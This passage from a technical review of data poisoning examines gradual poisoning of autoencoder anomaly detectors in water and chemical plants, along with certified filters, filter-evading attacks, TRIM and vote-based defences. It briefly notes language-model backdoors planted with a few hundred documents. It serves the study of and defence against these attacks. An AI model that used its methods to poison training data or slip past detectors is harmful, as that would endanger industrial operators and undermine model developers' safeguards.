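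The centroid results suggest how these choices might affect poisoning, although the exact formulas are unlikely to hold for a neural network. Training only on a recent window of data limits how long poison stays in the training set, but also removes the older honest data that would counteract it. An ensemble that keeps an old classifier should be harder to shift if that classifier still has enough weight in the result. Training on the model's own labels carries the greatest risk of a feedback loop, because one wrong label can make the next more likely.

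*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) automates the decision to update. Its network detector compares new traffic with clusters in the model's internal representation, using a confidence interval and the share of outliers to detect drift without labels. The model adapts only when the detector finds drift, which avoids unnecessary retraining. However, an attacker might be able to trigger an update by sending enough unusual traffic, or to keep each change too small to count as drift.

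*METANOIA* (2025) detects intrusions on individual computers using a graph of how programs, files and network connections interact. It learns continuously from the computer's logs, and the paper warns that simply adding such learning to an anomaly detector makes it worse at catching intrusions. A common way to stop a model from forgetting is to replay old examples during training, but some of these may be malicious. Filtering these out would require a reliable way to recognise malicious activity, which would make the detector unnecessary.

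## Poisoning attack detectors in industrial control systems

If the operator of a water works or a chemical plant retrains its anomaly detector on recent sensor readings, an attacker who controls a sensor supplies part of the training data. Nearly all the research on this comes from one group. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reported that a detector resisted all ten attacks they tried on data from a water treatment plant. But Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, poisoned a very similar detector in most of their tests on the same plant. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended that work to other plants, including a simulated one that reacts to the poison.

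### From the sensor to the detector

In a typical plant, sensors report water levels, flows or pressures to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that runs one part of the process. The PLC uses the readings to operate valves and pumps. It also sends the readings to the control room, where one computer displays them for the operators and another, the historian, stores them. The detector usually runs on the control room's network and receives whatever the PLC sends.

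All three papers assume that the attacker can falsify sensor readings but can't break into the network between the PLC and the control room. The attacker might replace a sensor, reprogram it or send false values along its cable. If the attacker reports that a full tank is nearly empty, the PLC leaves the inflow open and the tank overflows. But the detector receives the same false reading, so the attacker can't send it a harmless one instead. Kravchik and Shabtai consider this more realistic than letting the attacker send one set of values to the PLC and another to the detector, as earlier research did.

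This restriction gives the attacker a reason to try poisoning. A false reading extreme enough to cause an overflow looks abnormal to the detector, and one mild enough to pass may do no damage. By poisoning the detector first, the attacker could train it to accept the extreme reading.

A spare sensor on the same tank might not help the operator. According to the 2021 paper, spare sensors protect against faults, but a deliberate attacker can falsify all of them because they are in the same place and often come from the same supplier. In the experiments, however, the attacker falsifies only one sensor.

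### The autoencoder and its alert rule

The detector in all three papers is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and tries to reconstruct the original. In one version, the input is 20 consecutive readings of four signals, or 80 numbers. The network expands these to 160, compresses them to 53 and rebuilds the 80. It trains only on data from normal operation, so it learns how the signals usually move together, such as that a tank's level rises while water flows in. It reconstructs familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly.

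The residual at each moment is the largest error across all the signals. The detector raises an alert only if the residual stays above the detection threshold $\tau$ for a whole window, such as ten readings in a row:

$$\min_{k \,\in\, \text{window}} \; \max_{j} \; \left|\hat{x}_{k,j} - x_{k,j}\right| > \tau$$

Here $x_{k,j}$ is the reading of signal $j$ at time $k$, and $\hat{x}_{k,j}$ is the network's reconstruction of it. Requiring the residual to exceed the threshold throughout a window prevents a brief spike from setting off an alarm, but it also means the attacker only has to bring the residual down to the threshold once in every window. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a window with nine residuals of 0.5 and one of 0.19 raises no alert.

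Most of the experiments use a threshold of 0.2 on a scale where each signal's normal range is one unit wide. The detector therefore tolerates errors of up to a fifth of the normal range, which gives the attacker a wide margin for avoiding detection.

### Conditions the poison has to meet

The attacker wants the retrained detector to reconstruct a particular attack $X_a$ well enough that it raises no alert. This is again a bilevel problem, but with two extra conditions:

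$$\min_{D_p} \; L(X_a, \hat{w}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, w), \quad g(D_p) \le \tau, \quad g(D_{\text{val}}) \le \tau$$

where $g$ is the left-hand side of the alert rule, $D_p$ is the poison and $D_{\text{val}}$ is a set of normal readings. The condition on $D_p$ means that the poison itself must not raise an alert, because the researchers assume that the operator retrains only on data that raised none. The condition on $D_{\text{val}}$ means that the detector must not start raising alerts about normal operation, which would make the operator suspicious. If that happens during the calculation, the algorithm adds clean sequences until the false alarms stop. In a real plant, the attacker would presumably have to send honest readings for a while.

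An attacker has to falsify more than a few readings because the detector works on overlapping sequences. If each sequence contains 20 readings, a single reading appears in up to 20 sequences and affects the reconstruction of all of them. Each poison sample in these studies is therefore a long stretch of readings that covers at least one full cycle of the signal.

### Interpolation and back-gradient poisoning

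The group tried two ways of computing the poison. One of them, interpolation, starts with a normal sequence and the attack sequence, and tries a sequence halfway between them. If that sequence raises an alert, the algorithm takes a smaller step. Otherwise it adds the sequence to the training data, retrains the model and continues from there. It stops when the attack sequence no longer raises an alert or when the steps become too small to matter. This is a boiling-frog attack that moves in a straight line, like the best attack on a centroid detector.

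The other method is back-gradient poisoning, which Muñoz-González and colleagues had used against classifiers. It usually takes smaller steps than interpolation and doesn't have to follow a straight line.

In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues first compared the two methods on artificial signals made of noisy sine waves. The training data had 10,000 time steps, and each poison sample had 1,000. The attack raised one of the waves for 40 steps. At the wave's lowest point, back-gradient poisoning could usually hide an increase of 0.9, nearly the wave's full height, while interpolation could hide increases of between 0.4 and 0.8 and failed completely with the longest input sequences. At the highest point, where the false readings leave the normal range, neither method could hide an increase of more than 0.5. The network's last layer can't output values above 1, and the wave already reaches 0.5, so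 the network couldn't reconstruct a larger increase.

The attacks often needed more poisoned data than there was clean data. Hiding the increase of 0.9 took between 12 and 85 poisoned samples, or up to 85,000 time steps. The researchers describe this as a certain inherent robustness, because a longer attack gives operators more time to notice it and allows more time for normal changes in the plant to undo the poisoning.

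### Different results on the same water plant

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its public dataset contains 51 signals, recorded every second during seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks that falsify a sensor. They left out five others because the sensors behaved so differently in the two periods that the model couldn't predict their readings well.

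Most of the ten attacks were too extreme to hide at full strength. In attack 32, for example, the false water level was 1.81 on a scale where the normal maximum was 1. The researchers therefore weakened the attacks and looked for the strongest version of each that poison could hide. For six, they found no poison that worked even at a magnitude of 0.25. They count the other four as successes, at magnitudes between 0.35 and 0.55. One of these, attack 31, needed no poison because its residual was already below the threshold. The other three needed only one or two poison samples.

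Adding two related signals to the model stopped three of the four attacks, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped the fourth, attack 31. According to the abstract, the detector was resilient to all ten attacks, but this is true only of these stricter versions.

The 2021 paper tested seven of the same attacks, all on water level sensors, with input sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings. The table shows how many poison samples each attack needed. Attacks 3, 16 and 31 use the lower threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.2, one or two samples were enough to hide attacks 3 and 16 because they change the reading so slowly.

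| Attack and false reading | Threshold | Interpolation, 2 readings | Interpolation, 30 readings | Back-gradient, 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: level rises slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 7: level far too high | 0.2 | 1 | 15 | 11 |
| 16: level falls slowly | 0.1 | 3 | Failed | Failed |
| 31: level too low | 0.1 | 11 | 39 | Failed |
| 32: level far too high | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 33: level too high | 0.2 | 2 | 19 | Failed |
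| 36: level far too low | 0.2 | 1 | 32 | 9 |

Across all four sequence lengths, interpolation succeeded in 25 of 28 tests and back-gradient poisoning in 20. The attack descriptions come from the SWaT dataset. For attack 33, the paper also lists a negative magnitude, which would mean a falsely low reading, so it is unclear which direction the researchers simulated.

Back-gradient poisoning usually did better on artificial signals, but the simpler method did at least as well on real sensor data. The researchers suggest that small steps suit signals that depend closely on one another, such as the artificial sine waves, while larger steps suit real sensors, which are more loosely connected.

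### Why the result may have changed

Neither later paper cites the 2020 preprint or explains why its conclusion no longer held. Several parts of the experiment had changed:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, taken from the recording | Seven, simulated on normal data |
| Scale of normal readings | 0 to 1 | -0.5 to 0.5 |
| Signals in the model | Two, or four in some tests | Three or four |
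| Readings per input sequence | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Mean squared error at the end of training | Below 0.01 | 0.001 |

The number of signals can't explain the difference between the 2020 and 2021 results. For attacks 33 and 36, the 2021 model used the same four signals that had made poisoning impossible in 2020, yet one or two poison samples were enough. Sequence length can't explain the difference either, because the 2020 SWaT tests used only sequences of two readings, the length that was easiest to poison in 2021.

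The most likely cause seems to be how the researchers reconstructed the attacks, though this is an inference. The SWaT recording contains the false readings but not the true ones they replaced. In 2020, the researchers calculated a starting point for the poison from the recorded attacks. In 2021, they decided that attempts to recover the true readings were too imprecise, and instead applied the same kinds of change to stretches of the normal training data. A detector trained on those stretches should reconstruct every other signal well, so only the false reading should look wrong.

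In the recorded attacks, other signals may also have looked wrong, because the plant was reacting to the false readings or had changed since normal operation was recorded. The residual is the largest error across all signals, so one badly predicted signal is enough to raise an alert even if the poison has hidden the false reading. This would also explain why adding signals blocked poisoning in the 2020 preprint but not in the 2021 paper. If so, the preprint probably understated what an attacker with access to the true readings could do, while the 2021 paper left out the plant's reaction.

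More accurate training may also have helped the attacker. A mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, half the threshold. A small disturbance could then cause false alarms on normal data, which the attacker has to avoid. With a mean squared error of 0.001, the typical error is only about 0.03.

The change of scale doesn't alter how strict the threshold is, since both ranges are one unit wide, but it does affect which readings the network can reconstruct. The false level of 1.81 in attack 32 becomes 1.31 on the new scale. The 2021 network can't output more than 1, so the residual would be at least 0.31, which is above the threshold of 0.2 however much poison is used. If both papers scaled the sensor by the same normal range, the version of attack 32 that succeeded in 2021 must have been weaker than the recorded one. The magnitudes in the two papers don't show whether it was,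 because the preprint estimates how far a false reading goes beyond the normal range, while the later paper measures its distance from the true reading.

### Other water systems and less knowledge

The 2022 paper added two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated network that distributes water from several tanks, and WADI comes from a small working distribution system. In the BATADAL attacks, the attacker reports a low water level to make a tank overflow. Interpolation needed one to eight poison samples to hide these attacks, depending on the sequence length. Back-gradient poisoning needed one sample for short sequences and 40 for sequences of 20 readings, and it failed for sequences of 30. In the WADI attack, a false level causes the plant to add too much of a chemical. Interpolation needed one to three samples to hide this attack but failed for sequences of 30 readings. Back-gradient poisoning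 always succeeded but needed 18 to 135 samples.

These tests used only one kind of false reading per dataset, and the models included three or four signals, out of 43 in BATADAL and 126 in WADI. They show that the 2021 result wasn't specific to SWaT, but they don't show that an attacker could poison a detector that monitors a whole plant.

In all of these experiments, the attacker knows the model and how it trains. Kravchik and colleagues also used artificial signals to test attacks in which some of that knowledge was wrong. In one set of tests, the victim used a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, than the attacker assumed. They report that 40% of successful back-gradient attacks still worked when the victim used Momentum and 28% when it used Adam. They got those percentages by dividing 13 and 9 transferred attacks by 32 successful ones, but their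 detailed results list only 16 successful attacks. Dividing by 16 instead gives 81% and 56%.

A wrong guess about the victim's sequence length hurt the attack mainly when the guess was too high. Poison computed for a shorter sequence than the victim's worked in 18 of 20 tests, while poison computed for a longer one worked in 3 of 16. The researchers added all the poison to the training data at once, without checking whether the victim's detector would have accepted it, so these tests were easier than a real online attack. The results also suggest that detectors with longer sequences resist gradual poisoning partly because they raise alerts about the poison, and not because training on it has less effect.

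Poison computed for the autoencoder failed against a convolutional network in all 70 combinations of settings. It reduced that network's residual by about as much as the autoencoder's, but not enough to hide the attack. An attacker who computes poison for the wrong type of network may therefore make partial progress, but it is unknown whether a longer campaign would achieve more.

### A chemical plant that reacts to the poison

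Recorded data can't show how a plant would respond to false readings. If a level sensor reads too high, the PLC adjusts a valve, which changes a flow, and other controllers respond to that flow. The detector's inputs reflect all of these effects, so the poisoned data has to look normal even in signals that the attacker doesn't control.

To test this, the 2022 paper uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant that turns four gases into two liquids. The process has 41 measurements and 12 adjustable variables, and the paper's version uses 20 controllers to keep it stable. The plant shuts down if a pressure, level or temperature crosses a safety limit. The attacker wants to falsify one sensor's readings so that they cause a shutdown in a different part of the plant after the false readings have stopped.

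In one attack, the sensor for the flow out of a separator reads 7 units too high for nearly three hours. The controller closes a valve in response, so liquid builds up in the separator. The rising level makes the controllers gradually reopen the valve until the plant reaches a new balance. When the false readings stop, the true flow appears far too low, so the valve opens wide and liquid pours into the next vessel, the stripper. The stripper overfills, and the plant shuts down.

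Such attacks were hard to find because the controllers cope with small disturbances, while large ones cause an immediate and obvious shutdown. The same false reading may also cause a shutdown at one moment and not at another. The poison itself disturbs the plant too, which risks a premature shutdown that would reveal the attacker. In one test, after four poison samples, the plant shut down more often and in response to smaller attacks.

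The researchers dealt with these problems by training two extra models on simulator runs: a neural network that predicts how the other signals will respond to a false reading, and a classifier that estimates the probability of a shutdown. The attacker injects poison only when that probability is low, typically below 40%, and launches the attack only when it is above 80%. Each attack needed its own pair of models, and for one attack the shutdown classifier's data consisted of 19,537 test cases.

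The researchers used only interpolation on the running simulator because back-gradient poisoning was too unpredictable. The detector processed 20 readings at a time. The researchers ran the simulation with the poison and the attack, recorded the signals, and gave the recording to the detector, which trained on the poison before it processed the attack.

| False reading | Poison samples | Alerts without poison | Alerts with poison |
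|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of one gas too high for 3 hours | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| Flow out of the separator too high for 2.9 hours | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| Flow out of the separator too low for 2 hours | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| Flow out of the separator stuck at one value for 1.9 hours | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The 71 remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful. All four attacks therefore succeeded, with relatively little poison. These results are the best evidence that gradual poisoning can work on a plant that responds to it. They don't show how reliable the method is, because the paper gives one outcome per attack and no success rate.

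The preparation may matter more than the amount of poison. The researchers could run the simulator thousands of times and restart it after every shutdown, but an attacker would need an accurate simulation of the victim's plant or would have to experiment on the plant itself, where mistakes are visible. The detector monitored only three or four signals per attack, so it could have missed effects elsewhere in the plant.

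### Making the detectors harder to poison

Lowering the detection threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps and makes the final attack harder to hide. On SWaT, the group found that the threshold could be as low as 0.05, a quarter of its usual value, without causing false alarms. Attack 7 required more poison samples as the threshold fell, and below a certain point it became impossible. This suggests that a badly chosen threshold accounts for part of the attacks' success in 2021. If a plant's normal behaviour drifts, however, a threshold that caused no false alarms on one recording might cause many of them a few months later.

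Longer input sequences usually increase the number of poison samples needed, as the SWaT results show, and seem to reduce detection performance only slightly. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are genuine, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all the SWaT attacks, it fell from 0.846 with a single reading to 0.824 with 40.

The most promising defence runs two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and raises an alert if either of them does. The attacker then needs poison that both accept and that shifts both. These are the numbers of poison samples that interpolation needed on artificial signals:

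| Detector | Attack magnitude 0.4 | Attack magnitude 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 readings | 5 | 8 |
| 22 readings | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

At a magnitude of 0.5, an attacker needed 5 or 8 samples to poison either detector alone, but 62 to poison the pair. Those 62 samples contain 62,000 time steps, compared with 10,000 in the original training data. The attack still succeeded, so two detectors slow the attacker down but do not prevent poisoning. The group reports no test of this defence on real plant data or with back-gradient poisoning, which can take a less direct route.

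In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai also recommended adding more signals to the model. The later results weaken the evidence for this, because poisoning succeeded with the same four signals that had previously stopped it. Adding signals may still help if the plant reacts to false readings, since each added signal could also show the reaction. The Tennessee Eastman tests didn't examine how the number of signals affects poisoning.

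### What the attacker needs to know and how long it takes

The papers defend the white-box assumption on the grounds that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems and have the resources to gather detailed information. It is reasonable to assume that such an attacker knows the plant's design or the type of detector, but less obvious that they know the detector's current weights, which change with every retraining and are stored in the part of the network that the attacker is assumed to be unable to enter. An attacker who knew the training method and had the same readings could try to reproduce the weights, but the transfer tests show that small mistakes sometimes matter.

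The attacker also needs to know when the operator retrains the detector. The 2021 paper suggests that an attacker who doesn't know this could estimate the longest likely interval and wait at least that long between poison samples. In the experiments, the model retrains after every sample, so each sample can go a little further than the last. If a plant retrained once a week, the 39 samples for attack 31 would take about nine months, and the 62 samples for the pair of detectors would take more than a year. The shorter attacks, with one to five samples, would take only a few weeks.

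Kravchik and Shabtai also found, on artificial signals, that the number of poison samples needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. For their SWaT tests in 2020, they used training data only ten times as long as the attack, partly to save running time. A detector retrained on several weeks of data would probably be harder to poison than these experiments suggest.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. On a rented server, each step of the calculation took 28 to 47 seconds for interpolation and 53 to 84 seconds for back-gradient poisoning, so running to the limit of 300 steps would take at most about seven hours. The researchers say this is too slow for real-time poisoning, but if a plant retrains weekly, the attacker has days to prepare the next sample. Predicting what the plant will be doing when the sample arrives is likely to be harder.

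### Whether plants retrain their detectors this way

Kravchik and Shabtai call periodic retraining common in industrial systems but offer no evidence from operators. The 2021 and 2022 papers cite two cases. In one, researchers compared two datasets recorded at different times in the same test plant and found that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data until they retrained it. In the other, a model that predicts fuel flow in an industrial boiler needs retraining because the feeding process isn't standardised. These cases show why a plant might retrain, but neither shows a working plant that automatically retrains an attack detector.

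Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, describe a different practice. They say, also without citing a source, that many plants build their models offline, or refresh them periodically, from selected historian records. This practice wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker, because falsified readings that raise no alert also end up in the historian. But whoever selects the records might exclude an unusual period, and long gaps between updates would slow a gradual attack.

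Their experiment is independent of the Kravchik group but doesn't repeat its attacks. They mixed recorded SWaT attacks into the normal training data of eleven detectors, as might happen if someone exported data from the wrong period or forgot to label an attack. The added samples amounted to 1% to 10% of the clean training data. The samples didn't have to get past a detector first, as they would in online poisoning, so this kind of poisoning is easier. However, the researchers then set each detector's threshold using clean, labelled examples of attacks. This favours the defender, and a plant may not have such examples.

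Contamination sharply reduced the performance of neural detectors. An autoencoder that processes single readings had an F1 score of 0.87 without contamination and 0.57 with 10% contamination. One that processes sequences of 30 readings fell from 0.88 to 0.44 at 1%. Detectors that compare new readings with their nearest neighbours in the training data did even worse, with scores as low as 0.31 at 1%. The test design may partly explain this. For these detectors, the researchers split the data at random, so a reading from an attack could end up in the training data and the reading from the next second in the test data. The detector would then have a near-copy of the test reading among its normal examples.

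A detector that uses principal component analysis lost at most 0.045 from a clean score of 0.81. Gradually increasing chaff defeated a similar detector in the network traffic experiments, but that chaff was designed to change the directions the detector learns, whereas Ozbek and colleagues added attack samples without optimising them for any detector. Adding random noise to normal readings had little effect on any of the eleven detectors. Ozbek and colleagues caution that this holds only for the one noise level they tried and not for coordinated or persistent falsification, which a boiling-frog attacker would use.

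In their review of earlier work, Ozbek and colleagues cite only two studies of poisoning online detectors in industrial control systems, the 2021 and 2022 papers by Kravchik and colleagues. Nobody seems to have independently replicated either study, although Kravchik's group published its code. In 2021 the group called a test on a real plant the natural next step, but in 2022 it used a simulator because of the cost of so many experiments and the danger of overheating, high pressure or overflow.

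## Filtering, robust training and provenance as defences

A developer can try to remove a poison sample before training, limit its effect during training, or look for the damage in the finished model. Removing suspicious samples before training is called data sanitisation, and it works well on crude poison. In the straight-line example, the poison point at $(3, -3)$ is far from the clean points at $(1, 1)$, so a filter that removes distant points would drop it. An attacker who knows about the filter will choose a point that passes it, so the developer needs to know how much damage such a point can do.

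### A limit on the damage after filtering

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated this for linear classifiers with two classes, using two filters together. One removes samples too far from the average of their class. The other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

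For any weights $w$, the worst poison consists of copies of the accepted sample with the highest loss. This gives an upper limit on the loss after training:

$$U(w) = L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(w; x, y)$$

Here $F$ is the set of samples that the filter accepts and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poison samples per clean sample. If some weights have a clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on every accepted sample, then 30 poison samples per 100 clean ones can't push the loss above 0.09. The algorithm that searches for the lowest limit also produces an attack, which shows how close an attacker can get to that limit.

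The researchers first assumed an ideal filter with access to the true class averages. They then used a realistic one, which has to estimate them from the poisoned data.

| Task | Poison per 100 clean | Error before | Error with ideal filter | Error with realistic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 30 | 1% | At most 4% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 30 | 1% | At most 4% | 22% |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 3 | 12% | 23% | Not given |

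The 4% was the worst result from the attacks they tried. The guaranteed limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for dogs and fish. The reviews were much easier to attack because they contain nearly 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict. An attacker can combine these words in many ways without moving far from the class average.

The realistic filter does worse because the poison shifts the averages. Suppose it accepts everything within a distance $r$ of a class average, and the class has 100 honest samples centred on zero. If the attacker puts 30 poison samples at distance $d$, the average moves to $0.23d$, and the poison is only $0.77d$ away from it. The poison can therefore lie $1.3r$ from the true average. With three poison samples, it can lie only $1.03r$ away. In the digit experiment, the poison also turned the line between the two averages, so the filter accepted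 samples far on the wrong side. With up to 5 poison samples per 100 clean ones, the limits for both image tasks stayed low. (Medians, as in *ANTIDOTE*, are harder to shift.)

These guarantees assume that the filter doesn't remove important clean data and that the test data resembles the clean training data. Computing them also requires the clean data, which a victim of poisoning doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the method for comparing filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

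### Attacks designed to pass the filters

A year later, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the same three researchers tried to get poisoned data past five filters (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). Two were the filters from the earlier paper, used separately. The others removed samples that were far from their nearest neighbours, had a high training loss, or lay outside the main directions in which the data varies. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of every class.

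Adding 3 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. The researchers ran each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage against all five. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters.

The new attacks place the poison samples close together. A sample with several close neighbours looks normal to the nearest-neighbour filter, even if the whole group is far from any honest data. Fitting a group also reduces the total training loss more than fitting a single odd sample, so the group ends up with a low loss. Koh and colleagues prove that grouping doesn't weaken the attack on two common linear classifiers, because two distinct poison samples, one per class and repeated as often as necessary, can do whatever a more varied set can. Removing exact duplicates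 wouldn't help much because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

Grouping poisoned samples doesn't evade filters based on class averages, since a few samples barely move an average. To evade these filters, the attacker treats the filter as another limit on the permitted values and searches for the most harmful sample within it. The fastest version of this attack first picks harmful model weights, then solves for poisoned samples that lead to them. It took 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17% on the Enron emails, while a method based on influence functions took 286 minutes.

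The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The poison emails are only lists of word counts, and a person who read them might find them very strange. But the results show that tests against old attacks do little to predict how well a filter will work against an attacker who knows about the filter.

### Clean labels and small numbers

Clean-label poison passes any check that compares a sample with its label. In a feature-collision attack, for example, the poison can be a photo of a dog, correctly labelled "dog", with its pixels changed slightly so that a network represents it like a photo of a fish. A filter could still catch it by measuring distances in the network's internal representation, where it lies among photos of fish, but this requires a network similar to the one the attacker used. A developer who trains from scratch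 has no such representation to check before training starts.

A filter that removes the most unusual 5% of a class with 5,000 images discards 250 of them, even if only one is poisoned. The developer loses useful rare examples and can't be sure that the filter removed the poisoned image.

Discarding some honest text does a language model little harm, but recognising the poison is hard. In the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, the largest model was trained on the equivalent of roughly 156 million documents of the same length. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would discard about 156,000 honest documents. That loss would hardly affect the model, but there would be too many flagged documents to check by hand for poison.

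The filter wouldn't need to catch every poisoned document. Because 100 weren't enough to plant the backdoor, catching 150 of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack, unless the attacker submitted more to compensate. Several hundred random tokens should also be easy to recognise as gibberish. The ordinary prose that Hu and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in agents would be much harder to tell from legitimate text.

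### Testing the effect of each sample

Another defence, called reject on negative impact (RONI), trains the model with and without a sample and rejects the sample if it makes the model worse. Nelson and colleagues caught all their dictionary emails this way, but each of those emails contained tens of thousands of words. Most poison samples do little damage individually. If 300 samples together raise the error rate by 21 percentage points, each contributes 0.07 points on average. On a validation set of 50 emails, one extra mistake raises the error rate by 2 points, so the effect of a single sample is too small to detect.

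In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) tested RONI on regression models, which predict numbers instead of classes. In one test with ridge regression, the model's error was 18% higher with RONI than with no defence. RONI is also slow because it retrains the model so often, taking almost 16 seconds on a set of house prices, compared with 0.02 seconds for their proposed method. The validation set that RONI relies on may also contain poison.

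### Trimmed regression

The TRIM defence combines filtering with training. It fits a model to a random subset of the data, keeps the samples that this model predicts best, fits a new model to those, and repeats until the error stops changing.

Take the ten honest points at $(1, 1)$ and the poison at $(3, -3)$, and suppose TRIM keeps ten of the eleven. If the first random choice includes the poison, the fitted slope is

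$$w = \frac{9 - 9}{9 + 9} = 0$$

The squared error is 1 for each honest point and 9 for the poison. TRIM therefore drops the poison in the next round, and the slope returns to 1.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If there are $n$ honest samples and $\alpha n$ poison samples, the best possible trimmed model satisfies

$$\text{MSE}(D', \hat{w}) \le \frac{1}{1 - \alpha}\, \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}, w^*)$$

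where MSE is the mean squared error, $D'$ is some set of $(1-\alpha)n$ honest samples, and the right-hand loss is that of a model trained only on honest data. With 1,000 honest and 200 poison samples, the error on 800 of the honest samples is at most 1.25 times that loss. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 200, so an attacker who wants wrong predictions for a small group might succeed without violating it. TRIM may also settle on a model that isn't the best possible one, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

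In the experiments, TRIM worked better than its guarantee requires. In a task predicting patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, poison that made up 20% of the training data changed an undefended LASSO model's predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients. With TRIM, the mean squared error on all three datasets stayed within 1% of the clean model's. Two standard methods for handling outliers did far worse. In one test, Huber regression made the error more than three times as high as with no defence, and RANSAC left it at 4.66 times the clean model's. Both methods are designed to handle values that stand out, but the poison resembled the legitimate data.

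These attacks targeted an undefended model, so they don't show what an attacker who plans for TRIM could do. The 2026 paper *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* reports attacks designed to get past regression defences.

TRIM also requires an estimate of how many samples to drop. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it with estimates between 0% and 10%. The error increased both when the estimate was too low, which left poison in the data, and when it was too high, which removed useful samples. Developers rarely have a good estimate in practice, particularly if the true number may be zero.

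### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned samples without having to identify them. It divides the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a part based only on the sample's own content, so adding a poisoned sample doesn't move any others and affects only one model.

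Suppose 50 models classify an image, and 33 vote "frog", 12 vote "bird" and 5 vote for other classes. "Frog" leads by 21 votes. At worst, a poison sample turns one vote for "frog" into a vote for "bird", which reduces the lead by two. After ten poison samples, "frog" still leads by one vote, so ten can't change the result, whatever they contain. Eleven might. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result is safe against

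$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

inserted samples, or one fewer if an exact tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and inserts another, possibly in a different part. Ten changes therefore cover only five altered samples.

The guarantee also applies when the models have already trained on poisoned data. If the winner leads by 21 votes, removing up to ten poison samples wouldn't change the result. Unlike the limits on filtering, the guarantee can therefore be calculated without clean data. However, it holds for each input separately and shows only that the poison didn't change the answer, not that the answer is right.

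The cost is accuracy, because each model sees only a small part of the data. "Guaranteed" in this table is the number of inserted or deleted samples at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and protected:

| Dataset | Models | Guaranteed | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 77.0% | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 49.5% | 93.4% |
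| German road signs | 50 | 20 | 73.9% | 89.2% |
| German road signs | 100 | 4 | 35.6% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 9 | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 5 | 35.2% | 55.7% |

On the digits, 509 samples are about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, nine samples are less than 0.02%. The vote on CIFAR-10 is also about 25 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18, though Levine and Feizi used a different network. Adding more models increases the largest possible lead but makes each model worse, and on CIFAR-10 and the road signs the drop in model quality soon outweighs the larger possible lead.

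The results are much better if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn from all the images but only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images tolerated 392 flipped training labels.

Better voting rules can improve the guarantees, as in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), but the gains are probably limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ samples to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poison samples in a training set of $N$. If that is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner. Models that learn from fewer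 examples would then improve security more than new voting rules would.

The vote also protects against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. In principle, voting could also help with language models, though this is a calculation from the earlier results and not a tested defence. If a developer split the training text into three parts, each would contain about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents, too few to plant the backdoor. The attacker would need enough documents in at least two parts. But each model would learn from only a third of the text, the developer would have to run all three for every answer, and there is no obvious way to count votes between three differently worded answers.

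### Finding and removing backdoors

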